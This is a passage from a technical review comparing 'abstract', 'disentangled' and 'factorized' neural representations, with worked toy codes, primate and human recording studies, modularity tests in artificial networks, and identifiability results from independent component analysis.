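Some codes between these two keep most of the advantages of both. Adding a neuron with activity cv to code A gave a tetrahedron with the same shape and size as code C. Scaling that neuron's activity to δcv, with δ between 0 and 1, gives codes that range from code A (δ = 0) to the full tetrahedron (δ = 1). The old weights for context still work, but a decoder trained only on rewarded conditions will not learn them. In those conditions v = +1, so cv equals c, and the decoder treats the third neuron as a second context neuron, with a weight of δ relative to neuron 1. In the unrewarded conditions the third neuron's activity has the opposite sign to c, which lowers the decoder's sum from 1 to 1 − δ². The decoder still reads context correctly as long as δ is below 1.

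The table gives the scores when every neuron has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Code | PS for context | Context: trained on rewarded, tested on unrewarded | CCGP for context, all four choices | Ordinary decoding of agreement | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code A (δ = 0) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Distorted square (δ = 0.5) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
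| Code C | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The distorted square loses almost no accuracy here because the noise is small. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, accuracy on unrewarded conditions is 0.91, compared with 0.98 for the undistorted square, and agreement can be decoded 84% of the time. In simulations, Bernardi and colleagues found a surprisingly wide range of distortions that kept both CCGP and shattering dimensionality high.

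The gain in SD matters more as the number of conditions grows. A linear decoder can make two of the three even splits of a square's corners, but only seven of the 35 even splits of a cube's.

### How the two abstraction scores are related

For two binary variables, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a formula for PS: (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). Here ν is the strength of the interaction between the variables, relative to the strength of the variable that the decoder reads. In the distorted square ν = δ², which gives 0.75/1.25 = 0.6 when δ is 0.5. They also show that, if the noise is roughly normal, the accuracy of a decoder in the untrained conditions is approximately

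Φ(PS × d / 2σ)

where d is the distance between the average responses in the two test conditions, σ is the noise along the decoder's direction, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The formula assumes that the decoder's threshold sits midway between the two test conditions.

PS can also be high when generalization is poor. Suppose that context separates the rewarded conditions by 2 units and the unrewarded ones by only 0.2 units, in the same direction. PS is 1, but with noise of 0.5 the decoder is right in just 58% of unrewarded trials. Bernardi and colleagues warn about this case and add that CCGP can fall when the noise is stretched in an unhelpful direction or when the directions for different variables are not at right angles.

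Clustering can also produce a high CCGP. If all the conditions of one context produce nearly the same response, context generalizes perfectly, but nothing else can be decoded and SD is close to chance. Measuring how tightly conditions cluster is therefore a poor substitute for CCGP. In the monkeys' recordings, context would have appeared abstract only in the hippocampus if judged by clustering alone.

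Bernardi and colleagues also checked their scores on an artificial network for which they knew which variables should be abstract. They trained it on images of the handwritten digits 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. In the last hidden layer, these were the only two of the 35 groupings with a CCGP significantly above the random baseline. Every grouping could be decoded, and SD was 0.96.

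Yang and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why training on a variable makes it abstract. They solved the learning process exactly for a simplified two-layer linear network, in which PS at the end of training depends on the product of two values of ν, one for the inputs and one for the target outputs. If the network only has to report each variable separately, the targets contain no interaction, so the product is zero and PS reaches 1. Realistic networks often fall short of this. For example, when they trained a deep network on pictures of coloured 3D shapes, its PS levelled off well below 1.

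### Monkeys with two unmarked contexts

In the main experiment, the monkeys' behaviour shows that they had learned how the two sets of rules were related. After the rules switched, once a monkey had seen one image under the new rules, it performed above chance on images it had not yet seen under them.

The team recorded 629 neurons in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex. Few neurons in any area were recorded simultaneously, so the researchers built artificial population responses by combining trials of the same condition from different sessions. This discards most of the noise correlations between neurons, and those correlations could raise or lower the accuracy of a real downstream readout.

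They examined two 900-millisecond windows. The first ended 100 milliseconds after the image appeared, before visual signals reach these areas, so its value and action are those of the previous trial. The second began when the first ended, and its value and action are those of the current trial.

| Area | Abstract before the image | SD before | Abstract after the image | SD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
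| Hippocampus | context, value | 0.70 | context, value, action | 0.88 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal | context, value, action | 0.75 | value, action | 0.89 |
| Anterior cingulate | context, value, action | 0.74 | value, action; context very weakly | 0.88 |

Before the image appeared, a decoder could read most of the 35 groupings in every area, but very few had a CCGP above chance. In the hippocampus, for example, a decoder trained on all eight conditions could read action, but one trained on six could not reliably read it in the remaining two. A conventional analysis would have missed this difference and reported that all three areas represent context, value and action.

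The real SD exceeded that of every perfectly factorized artificial population built for comparison, by more than ten times the standard deviation among them. The comparison was needed because even a cube allows a decoder to separate some groupings. For each area, the team placed the eight conditions at the corners of a box and adjusted the lengths of its sides until the CCGP values for context, value and action matched the real ones on average. They then generated noisy trials and computed SD, repeating this 100 times for each area and each window.

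This result rules out an exact box with equal noise in all directions, the kind of noise the artificial populations had. It is consistent with a distorted box, the eight-condition equivalent of the distorted square. The test does not show how large the distortion is, and a modest amount of nonlinear mixing can raise SD considerably when noise is low.

The two kinds of decoding differed most clearly after the image appeared, when ordinary decoding of context in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was about 0.9 accurate but CCGP was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex before the image, ordinary decoding of context was also about 0.9 accurate, but CCGP was about 0.8, so a decoder of context also worked on new conditions there.

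The loss may occur because the monkey has to combine context with the image to choose an action, since the same image needs different actions in different contexts. This requires nonlinear mixing, which makes the coding direction for context vary across conditions. Bernardi and colleagues consider this explanation untested, because the decision happened too quickly for them to measure the geometry during it without recording more neurons.

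Abstraction did not depend on a minority of specialised neurons. CCGP fell about as fast when the researchers removed the neurons with the purest selectivity as when they removed those with the largest decoding weights overall, regardless of the mixture of variables those neurons encoded. CCGP for context was lower in all three areas on trials where the monkeys made mistakes.

### Prefrontal neurons during learning

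Bernardi and colleagues began recording only after their monkeys had mastered the task, so their data cannot show how the geometry arose. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded from the first day of training. Two macaques saw a blue or green circle, followed by a square or a diamond. Only blue with a square and green with a diamond led to a reward. This rule is an exclusive-or, so neither colour nor shape alone predicts the reward. The shapes also varied in width, which was irrelevant. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes still, and the team measured learning by how often the monkeys looked away prematurely on unrewarded trials.

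Each monkey had 25 daily sessions across two experiments, and the researchers divided the sessions of each experiment into four stages. They moved the electrodes before every session to record new neurons, so changes between stages are differences between samples of neurons.

The first experiment yielded 376 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex. Early on, a decoder could read colour, shape and their exclusive-or combination, and the neurons' preferences were statistically indistinguishable from random mixtures of the three. By the last stage, decoding had fallen for colour, shape and width but not for the combination. SD over the 35 groupings also fell (P = 0.01), and the share of variance along the population's main direction rose from 47% to 58%. The neurons had moved towards responding only to the combination that predicted the reward. These neurons have nonlinear mixed selectivity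 when described in terms of colour and shape, but nearly pure selectivity when described in terms of reward.

The decoder's generalization for the combination also improved, although this could have reflected an expectation of reward. The second experiment, with 356 neurons, avoided that problem. The researchers added two colours, pink and khaki, which played the same roles as blue and green. Each colour indicated which shape would bring a reward, so the colours defined two contexts. They trained a decoder to distinguish the contexts using one pair of colours and tested it on the other pair. The decoder used activity from before the shape appeared, when the monkey could not yet know whether a reward was coming.

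Ordinary decoding of context was equally good in the first and last stages, but generalization between the colour pairs rose (P = 0.023) and ended close to that level. Single neurons changed in the same way. The correlation between a neuron's preference for context in one colour pair and its preference in the other rose from −0.15 (not significantly different from zero) in the first stage to 0.37 in the last. For shape, it rose from 0.15 to 0.48. The exclusive-or combination generalized from the start, perhaps because the shapes were already familiar.

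This is good evidence that a population can carry the same information throughout learning while its format changes. The statistical support is moderate, since the study had two animals and used one-sided tests for several of its main predictions. The study's generalization scores are not directly comparable with CCGP in the earlier study. In the first experiment, Wójcik and colleagues trained each decoder on two conditions per side and tested it on the other two, which gives 36 splits instead of 16 and makes the test harder.

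SD fell with learning in this study, whereas it was high in the fully trained monkeys of Bernardi and colleagues. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that the tasks explain the difference. Width never mattered in their own task, so the prefrontal cortex could stop representing it. When rules alternate between blocks, as they did for Bernardi's monkeys, currently irrelevant information may soon be needed again, so there is a reason to keep it.

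### One readout for several positions in the human hippocampus

In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024) recorded neurons in epilepsy patients whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. They found that hippocampal neurons represented several task variables in an abstract format once the patients had learned to make the inferences the task required.

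Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, studied a continuous task instead of a fixed set of conditions. They recorded 726 hippocampal neurons from 21 patients who used a joystick to chase one or two fleeing squares (the prey) around a screen. When there were two, the patient chose which to pursue. About 29% of neurons tracked the patient's own position, 26% tracked that of the chosen prey and 19% that of the other prey, and many tracked more than one. The population encoded these positions along largely separate directions. On an index from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), the overlap between the code for the patient's own position and the code for each prey's position was between 0.12 and 0.17.

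The team then tested whether a decoder trained to tell left from right for one position would also work for another. They call the result CCGP, but their procedure differs from that of Bernardi and colleagues, who left out conditions within a single grouping. The team instead tested whether a readout carries over from one object to another.

| Decoder trained on | Tested on own position | Tested on chosen prey | Tested on unchosen prey |
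|---|---|---|---|
| Own position | – | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Chosen prey | – | – | 0.26 |
| Gaze position | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.44 (not significant) |

Gaze data came from a smaller group of patients. The scores of 0.32 and 0.26 are significantly below chance, so the decoder is usually wrong, as it was for agreement in code A. Activity that signals "left" for the patient's own position tends to signal "right" for the unchosen prey. Chericoni and colleagues count this as generalization with a reversed axis. Bernardi and colleagues require CCGP to be above the random baseline, so under their definition left and right would not be abstract across these two positions. A downstream neuron that used one fixed readout for both positions would usually get the unchosen prey wrong.

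Correlations between positions in the task could also explain these numbers more simply. A patient chasing a square is usually on the same side of the screen as that square, and may often be on the opposite side from the one they ignore. The researchers computed all the activity patterns from the same stretches of recording, sorted first by one position and then by another. A neuron that followed only the patient's own position would therefore appear to follow the chosen prey and to have the reverse tuning for the unchosen one. The team used a regression model that can separate correlated positions to measure the tuning of single neurons, but the decoders used average firing rates for each region of the screen. A version of the task in which the positions varied independently would show how much of the generalization comes from the neural code rather than from these correlations.

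## Whether the two words name one property

Code B represents context and value in an abstract format, but both of its disentanglement scores are zero, so abstraction and disentanglement are different properties. One way to see how they differ is to take a code that has one of the properties, change the neurons' activity by a fixed rule, and check whether the changed code still has that property.

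### Changes that each property survives

Reordering the neurons affects neither property. Multiplying one neuron's activity by a constant also preserves disentanglement, because a neuron that responded only to context still does. MIG stays the same too, since the information a neuron carries does not depend on the units used to measure its firing. But rotation destroys disentanglement, since it turns code A into code B.

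Abstraction follows almost the opposite pattern. Bernardi and colleagues state that CCGP does not change under "a linear operation like rotation" if the decoder is linear. The decoder must also treat all directions alike. A decoder penalized for each neuron it uses will do better on code A than on a rotated copy of it.

Rescaling a single neuron, however, can damage an abstract format. If neuron 1's responses in code B double, the rewarded conditions sit at (0, 1.41) for context +1 and (−2.83, 0) for context −1. A decoder that learns context from these two points uses weights in the ratio 2 to 1 and a threshold of −2.12. In the unrewarded conditions, the weighted sum is 5.66 for context +1 and −1.41 for context −1. Both sums are above the threshold, so the decoder assigns both conditions to context +1 and is right half the time. The same doubling in code A only stretches the square into a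 rectangle, and decoders for both variables still generalize. Researchers often rescale every neuron to the same variance before decoding. With mixed neurons, this step can change CCGP, though it cannot change MIG.

### A sheared square

Doubling neuron 1 did damage because the directions for context and value in code B were no longer at right angles. A simpler code isolates the effect. Let neuron 2 equal v and neuron 1 equal c + kv, so that the four conditions sit at

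c(1, 0) + v(k, 1).

When k = 0, this is code A. As k grows, the square slants into a parallelogram (a shear). Switching the context always changes neuron 1 by 2 and leaves neuron 2 unchanged, so PS for context is 1 for every k. The shear loses no information, because neuron 1 minus k times neuron 2 equals c.

Now train a decoder on the rewarded conditions, where v = +1. Neuron 2 is constant there, so it gets no weight. Neuron 1 is k + 1 in one context and k − 1 in the other, and the threshold that leaves the widest margin is k. In the unrewarded conditions neuron 1 equals c − k, which relative to the threshold is

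c − 2k.

If k is below 0.5, this has the same sign as c and the decoder is right. At k = 1 it is −1 in one context and −3 in the other, so the decoder gives the same answer for both and performs at chance. The table assumes independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each neuron.

| k | Angle between the directions for context and value | PS for context | Ordinary decoding of context | Trained on rewarded, tested on unrewarded |
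|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 76° | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 68° | 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 63° | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 45° | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The approximation that Yang and colleagues derived from PS would predict 1.00 in every row, because the learned threshold is 2k away from the midpoint that the approximation assumes.

How much a shear matters depends on the training conditions. With a third neuron that carries the correct action, there are eight conditions. If k is still 1 and there is no noise, 14 of the 16 ways of leaving out two conditions now give perfect generalization. In the other two, both test conditions fall exactly on the threshold, so CCGP is 0.94 overall. The six training conditions include both values in each context, so the decoder can usually learn to subtract neuron 2 from neuron 1. In the two-variable case it never saw value change,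 so it could not learn this. CCGP tolerates any rotation, but it tolerates other linear maps only to the extent that the decoder can learn from the training conditions how the variables overlap.

### A pure neuron that a linear decoder cannot read

A representation can also be disentangled without being abstract. Suppose one neuron responds only to an object's size, firing at 2 spikes per second for small objects, 3 for medium ones and 1 for large ones, and a second neuron carries context. Each neuron depends on one factor, the size neuron's firing rate determines the size exactly, and MIG is 1. But a linear decoder cannot separate small objects from the rest, because their firing rate lies between the other two. The best threshold classifies two of the three sizes correctly. A linear estimate of size, with the sizes numbered 1 to 3, accounts for a quarter of the variance in size.

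*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) points out that even if each unit encodes information about at most one factor, the map from the factor to the unit may be arbitrarily complex. It could shuffle the factor's values or give several of them the same activity. The paper therefore proposes a stricter property, alignment, which combines disentanglement with a simple map from factor to unit. The paper focuses on whether a person can give the unit a name, but a complex map causes a similar problem for a downstream neuron that computes a weighted sum.

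A shuffle of this kind needs a factor with at least three levels, because a threshold can always separate two different rates. The factors in codes A and B have only two levels, so the problem did not arise there. The problem is common with continuous factors. For example, a neuron purely selective for the viewing angle of a head may fire most for the frontal view and at the same lower rate for the left and right profiles, so its rate cannot distinguish left from right.

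If a code is disentangled and a linear decoder can read a factor from it, the code is also abstract for that factor. Suppose the decoder is trained with the other factors held constant. Only the neurons that encode the factor then respond differently across training conditions, so, noise aside, only they get any weight. Changing the other factors later does not affect these neurons, so the same decoder still works. An abstract code need not be disentangled, as code B shows.

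### Competing definitions

Much of the disagreement over whether the two properties coincide arises because authors use the same words for different conditions. Whittington and colleagues use "disentangled" in the narrow sense. Their definition allows several neurons to encode the same factor, which MIG penalises, so they use a different score, the mutual information ratio (MIR). For each active neuron, MIR divides the neuron's information about its best factor by the sum of its information about all the factors. It then averages these ratios over neurons and rescales the result, so that 0 means no preference and 1 means that every neuron carries information about a single factor. MIR is 1 for code A and for the population with ten copies of each of code A's neurons, and 0 for code B and for the pair of one mixed neuron and one silent neuron. All four scores fit the definition, but not all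 of MIG's do. MIR would also be 1 for the size neuron, although in their theorem each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the factors, which excludes shuffled levels.

Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, supply a framework for the wider senses. Put the average responses in a table with one row per neuron and one column per condition. Comparing the columns reveals the geometry of the population, which they define so that rotating or scaling the whole arrangement makes no difference. Comparing the rows reveals modularity, meaning groups of neurons with similar preferences. Their glossary has a separate word for each of three properties:

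- An abstract representation enables generalization with respect to certain variables.
- A disentangled or factorized representation encodes two variables along orthogonal directions (directions at right angles), so that the representation of one does not depend on the other.
- In an aligned representation, different groups of neurons encode different variables.

By this glossary, code B is disentangled but not aligned. The body of the article uses the terms more loosely, with abstract representations "alternatively known as" factorized or disentangled ones.

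*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) adapts the glossary. It defines a representation as abstract if it encodes each factor linearly and the factors lie in approximately orthogonal directions, and as disentangled if it encodes the factors orthogonally, whether or not linearly. Abstraction is then the stricter property, and every abstract representation is disentangled, except that abstraction requires only approximate orthogonality. In the narrow sense of disentanglement, an abstract representation need not be disentangled. The paper's results section does not follow its definitions. It treats successful generalization by a linear decoder as evidence only of abstractness, then separately tests whether the factors are orthogonal and calls this disentanglement.

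Their definitions also require that a suitable decoder exist, but not that a trained decoder learn it. Code C, where each neuron fires in one condition, has suitable weights for both context and value, and the two sets are orthogonal. It therefore counts as abstract under this definition, even though its CCGP is at chance. Vafidis and colleagues do test generalization directly in their experiments, by training a decoder on three quadrants of a two-factor space and testing it on the fourth.

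They cite the symmetry-based definition of Higgins and colleagues to support disregarding single neurons. That definition is even looser, because its independent subspaces need not be at right angles. The sheared square satisfies it for every k, because switching the context moves activity along one fixed direction and switching the value moves it along another.

The table applies these definitions to five codes. The last column shows whether a linear readout trained to decode one factor while the other was constant still works when the other changes.

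| Code | One factor per neuron (Whittington and colleagues) | Disentangled (Vafidis and colleagues) | Abstract (Vafidis and colleagues) | Disentangled (Higgins and colleagues) | Readout carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code A | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Code B | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sheared square, k = 1 | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Code C | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Size neuron and context neuron | yes | yes | no | yes | not for "small against the rest" |

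No two columns are the same.

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, treat abstraction as what machine learning calls disentanglement, but explain how their measures differ from those behind the β-VAE. In their first measure, which is nearly the same as CCGP, a linear classifier learns a category from half of the latent variable space and is tested on the other half. In the second, a linear regression has to predict a latent variable's actual value in the untrained half. The regression is a much stricter test, because a code can put stimuli on the correct side of a boundary while distorting the distances between them. They call a code fully abstract if it does well on both measures and partially abstract if only the classifier generalizes.

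Neither measure depends on whether single neurons carry single variables. Johnston and Fusi describe the code that the β-VAE aims for as a special case, in which the axes of the population line up with the variables. They see it as an advantage that the two measures are unaffected by linear mixing, since a population in which no neuron carries a single variable can generalize perfectly and still score poorly on many machine-learning measures of disentanglement.

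"Untangled" has a weaker meaning than any of these. It comes from work on object recognition by James DiCarlo and David Cox, who considered the set of a population's responses to one object as its position, pose and lighting change. Vision scientists call such sets untangled when a flat boundary can separate those of different objects. This condition concerns ordinary decoding, where the training data include every kind of view. If untangling requires only linear separability, code C is untangled for context, value and their agreement, but abstract for none of them.

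### Factorization in the macaque visual system

A neural population can untangle objects in two ways. It can become invariant, responding only to an object's identity, or it can keep the other information in directions that do not interfere with identity. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* (Lindsey and Issa, 2024) calls the second strategy factorization and measures it separately from invariance.

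To score a parameter such as pose, they vary it alone and measure how much the population's responses vary as a result. They then find the subspace that contains most of the variance due to the other parameters. Let a be the part of the pose variance that falls inside this subspace, b the part that falls outside it, and c the variance due to the other parameters. (This c is unrelated to context.) Then

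factorization = 1 − a/(a + b)

invariance = 1 − (a + b)/(a + b + c).

Codes A and B both have a factorization of 1, because the effect of value is entirely at right angles to the effect of context. The sheared square has a factorization of 1/(1 + k²), which is 0.8 at k = 0.5 and 0.5 at k = 1. The arrangement of a factor's levels within its own subspace doesn't affect the score, so the size neuron and context neuron also score 1. Factorization therefore doesn't change when the code is rotated or the levels are shuffled, but a shear reduces it. Neither CCGP nor MIG has this combination of properties. In a simulation with two binary variables among ten varying dimensions, Lindsey and Issa found that slanting the square into a parallelogram made a linear classifier much less accurate when it had few training examples, although the variables remained linearly separable.

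They applied the scores to existing recordings from macaques that had viewed images in which the object's identity varied independently of its pose and background. The recordings came from V4 and the inferotemporal cortex (IT), successive stages of the brain's object-recognition pathway. In both areas, identity was more factorized from the other variables than in a shuffled control. Factorization and invariance both rose from V4 to IT.

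The control matters because factorization tends to rise with dimensionality even if the code has no organisation. The cosine between two random directions in a population of N neurons is typically about 1/√N, or 0.03 for 1,000 neurons, so near-orthogonality alone is weak evidence of structure in a large population. For the same reason, a random mixture of two factors across many neurons behaves much like a rotation. Strong shears are a greater risk in small populations or when one factor affects activity much more than the other.

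Lindsey and Issa tested whether factorization helps decoding by rotating the average responses to different objects in the recorded data so that they overlapped more with the variation within each object. Rotating the whole population instead would have changed nothing for the decoder. Their rotation preserved the neurons' mean firing rates, the population's covariance and its invariance, but object decoding became much worse in both areas. Invariance alone therefore left a large part of the original performance unexplained.

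Lindsey and Issa's remaining evidence comes from artificial networks. They made 4,000 images by varying the background, lighting, camera viewpoint or object pose of 100 scenes, and scored a large collection of vision models on them. Training made the models more factorized for all four parameters. It usually increased invariance to background and lighting but reduced it for pose and viewpoint. Across 12 datasets of neural activity and behaviour from monkeys and humans, models with higher factorization tended to predict the data better. Invariance to pose and viewpoint showed no such relationship. These correlations between models are only indirect evidence about how the brain arranges lighting or viewpoint. They also don't show how single neurons behave because, as Lindsey and Issa note, mixed neurons can produce a perfectly factorized population.

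### Modularity of units, rotations and linear maps

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) ask whether two functions of a network, such as two tasks, depend on separate parts of its activity. They define levels of modularity that differ in which changes to the activity are allowed. At the unit level, the functions must use different neurons. At the orthogonal level, they must use different directions after some rotation of the activity. At the linear level, any invertible linear map may separate them, within a limit on how much more it stretches some directions than others. Functions that are modular at one level are also modular at the levels after it. If context and value served different functions, code A would be modular at every level, code B at the orthogonal and linear levels, and the sheared square only at the linear level.

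The test is causal. For recurrent networks, which process a sequence of inputs over time, it works as follows:

1. Learn a map Q that divides the transformed activity into a block for task 1, a block for task 2 and a remainder. Training rewards maps for which a linear readout of each block can perform its own task.
2. Run the network again and set one block to zero at every time step, converting the activity back with the inverse of Q each time.
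3. Measure the loss of accuracy on both tasks, and repeat with the other block.

Neurologists call it a double dissociation when damage to one place impairs only one ability and damage to another place impairs only the other. Saha and colleagues score it with the double dissociation index,

DDI = max(min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0).

S₁ and S₂ are the losses on tasks 1 and 2 when each task's own block is removed, and C₁ and C₂ are the losses when the other task's block is removed. If S₁ = 0.40, S₂ = 0.35, C₁ = 0.05 and C₂ = 0.10, the index is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25.

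One study trained networks of 256 units on 11 cognitive tasks and examined two that share no computation. In one, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it must report which of two stimuli is stronger. The study compared two activation functions, which turn a unit's input into its activity. Softplus gives only positive activity, while tanh gives values between −1 and 1.

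| Level | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus network, 74% of units were specialised for one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh network. Earlier researchers had concluded from such figures that tanh networks lack modules. Removing the tanh network's most specialised units did as much harm to the wrong task as to the right one, and even a search for a better assignment of units to tasks raised the index only to 0.08. A rotation was enough to reveal a clear dissociation. (The small drop from 0.73 to 0.70 for softplus must come from imperfect optimisation, because every rotation is also a linear map.)

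In another task, ten tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a context signal specified which one to report. Unit-level and orthogonal decompositions both gave an index near zero, but a linear map to two blocks of 15 dimensions gave 0.28. Removing the motion block reduced accuracy on motion by about 39% and on colour by less than 4%.

The same networks show that a network may not use a direction that can be decoded from its activity. Regression found one direction that predicted the motion evidence with an R² of 0.77 and another that predicted colour with 0.76, and the two were almost exactly orthogonal. Removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The computation depended on a larger subspace. CCGP and PS, like any measure computed from recorded activity alone, cannot distinguish the directions a network uses from those that can only be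 decoded.

A flexible enough map might create the separation that the method finds. Saha and colleagues checked for this on the motion and colour networks. Maps with the same amount of stretching but random orientations had an average index of 0.001, and maps fitted to shuffled targets had 0.01, against 0.26 for the properly trained maps in the same comparison. The index also stayed low, as it should, for pairs of tasks that share a computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them, where it was never above 0.052.

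The tests in pretrained vision and language models scored each block by which images or sentences ended up close together in it. In one image model, a picture's nearest neighbours in the "style" block shared its style 16 times as often as its neighbours in the "content" block did. With a rotation the ratio was 7, and with a regrouping of units it was 1.1. This is weaker evidence than the ablations because nothing was removed, so it does not show that the model relies on the separation. Some of the learned maps also stretched one direction about 10,000 times more than another. Separations that need such extreme stretching may be of little use to a downstream neuron that receives noisy signals. The sheared square also shows that linear separability does not guarantee that a readout will generalize.

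### One word or several

The case for using one broad word rests on what the codes have in common. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of metrics, gives the example of a perfect code that has been rotated. The factors are still independent of each other, but the usual scores fall because each factor now affects several units. The review recommends scores that are computed after finding the right viewpoint on the code. Vafidis and colleagues urge both computer scientists and neuroscientists to drop the requirement that each neuron respond to only one factor. Units in their trained networks responded to both factors, yet a linear decoder could isolate each one, which a score based on units would have missed. Ostojic and Fusi give another reason to think that the behaviour of single units can be incidental. In models of context-dependent decisions, networks that start with strong output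 weights keep randomly mixed neurons, while those that start with weak ones develop specialised neurons, and both solve the task.

These arguments are good reasons to measure geometry, but weaker reasons to give it the same name as single-neuron selectivity. The axes of a neural population have a physical meaning that other directions lack, because each belongs to a cell with its own threshold, noise and connections. Saha and colleagues point out that with unit-level modules a downstream circuit needs connections only to the neurons for its own function, and that damage in one place can spare unrelated functions. If neuron 2 dies, code A loses only its information about value, whereas code B loses accuracy on both variables. A rotation that doesn't affect a decoder with access to every neuron can harm one with access to only half of them.

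A shared name also encourages people to use evidence for one property as evidence for the other, but that inference is valid in only one direction. Ostojic and Fusi list the face areas of the monkey brain among the places where researchers have found signatures of abstract representations. If each neuron there varies roughly linearly with one factor, the representation is abstract. But a high CCGP in the hippocampus or prefrontal cortex is not evidence that single neurons there carry single factors.

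Mathematical guarantees differ in the same way. Vafidis and colleagues prove that networks which perform enough classification tasks optimally must make the factors linearly decodable, but individual neurons can still mix them. Whittington and colleagues prove, under stronger assumptions about nonnegative activity and energy use, that each neuron will represent at most one factor. A reader told only that a network "provably disentangles" therefore cannot tell whether to expect code A or code B. It is clearer to use "disentangled" for one factor per unit, "abstract" for readouts that generalize, and "factorized" for orthogonal subspaces, and to state which changes to the code would leave a claim true.

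## Why unlabelled data cannot single out the true factors

Someone who knows the context and value on every trial can tell code A from code B by checking each neuron against the two variables. A β-VAE has only the images, so it can favour one code only if the images, or an assumption built into the network, favour that code. Statisticians call a factor identifiable if unlimited data would determine it up to a stated set of harmless changes, such as reordering the units or flipping a sign. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) point out in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that identifiability is a property of the model, not of the estimation method. If two sets of factors would produce the same data, a better algorithm cannot tell them apart.

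### Linear mixtures of independent sources

In statistics, independent component analysis (ICA) aims to recover independent sources from mixtures of them. In the standard example, several people talk at once while several microphones each record a different mixture of their voices. If the mixing is linear, the recordings are x = As, where s lists the sources and A is a table of weights. The goal is to find A and s from x alone.

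This fails when the sources are normally distributed (Gaussian). A Gaussian distribution is completely described by its means and covariances, which are too few to determine the weights. With ten sources and ten microphones, there are 100 weights but only 55 distinct variances and covariances. The missing 45 numbers are the angles that specify a rotation in ten dimensions. Independent Gaussian sources of equal variance form a round cloud, which rotation leaves unchanged.

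Two independent sources, each uniform between −1 and 1, fill a square when plotted against each other. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, whose coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because one coordinate must be zero whenever the other is at either extreme. Only the original axes, up to order and sign, make the coordinates independent.

Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof for sources with smooth densities. With two sources of equal variance, it comes down to one equation. Let p₁ and p₂ be the densities of the sources, and let d₁ and d₂ be the second derivatives of log p₁ and log p₂. If rotating the sources by an angle θ leaves them independent, then at every point

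(d₁ − d₂) sin θ cos θ = 0.

Either θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only reorders the sources or flips their signs, or d₁ equals d₂ everywhere. But d₁ depends only on the first source and d₂ only on the second, so they can be equal everywhere only if both are constant. A source whose log density has a constant second derivative is Gaussian, so linear mixtures are identifiable if at most one source is Gaussian.

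### Nonlinear mixtures

Images are not linear mixtures of their factors. Moving an object changes which pixels are bright, and no weighted sum of the factors reproduces that. According to the textbook chapter *Nonlinear ICA*, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen studied the general case in 1999, x = f(s), where the data x can be any smooth, invertible function f of the sources s. They showed that solutions with independent components always exist, and that there are infinitely many unless f is restricted. Two variables can each be a mixture of the same two sources and still be independent of each other.

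One way to build such a solution goes back to Georges Darmois in the early 1950s. For two observed variables:

1. Replace x₁ with its percentile, the share of the data in which the variable is smaller. The result, y₁, is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace x₂ with its percentile among only those data points that have the same x₁. The result, y₂, is uniform whatever the value of x₁, so it is independent of y₁.

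Suppose that the sources s₁ and s₂ are uniform between 0 and 1, and that the data are their sum and their difference. As long as the sum is at most 1, the construction gives

y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)²/2 and y₂ = s₁/(s₁ + s₂).

The outputs are a rescaled total and the first source's share of it. If s₁ rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while s₂ stays at 0.3, y₁ rises from 0.125 to 0.18 and y₂ from 0.4 to 0.5. Both outputs depend on both sources, yet they are independent of each other. This mixture is linear and the sources are not Gaussian, so a method restricted to linear solutions would recover s₁ and s₂ from the same data. If the method allows every smooth function, the data's statistics give no basis for choosing s₁ and s₂ over the total and the share.

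Knowing that the sources are non-Gaussian doesn't help here. As Hyvärinen and colleagues explain, one can reshape each output separately to have any distribution, including that of the true source. One can also transform the data first, so almost any quantity computed from the data can serve as one of the "independent components".

### Theorem 1 of Locatello and colleagues

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, made the corresponding argument for disentanglement. Their Theorem 1 concerns two or more independent factors, z = (z₁, …, z_d), with a joint density p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). It states that there are infinitely many invertible functions f, from the space of factors to itself, with two properties:

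- Every output depends on every factor. The derivative of output i with respect to factor j is non-zero almost everywhere, for all i and j.
- The outputs have the same joint distribution as the factors.

They prove it by constructing f:

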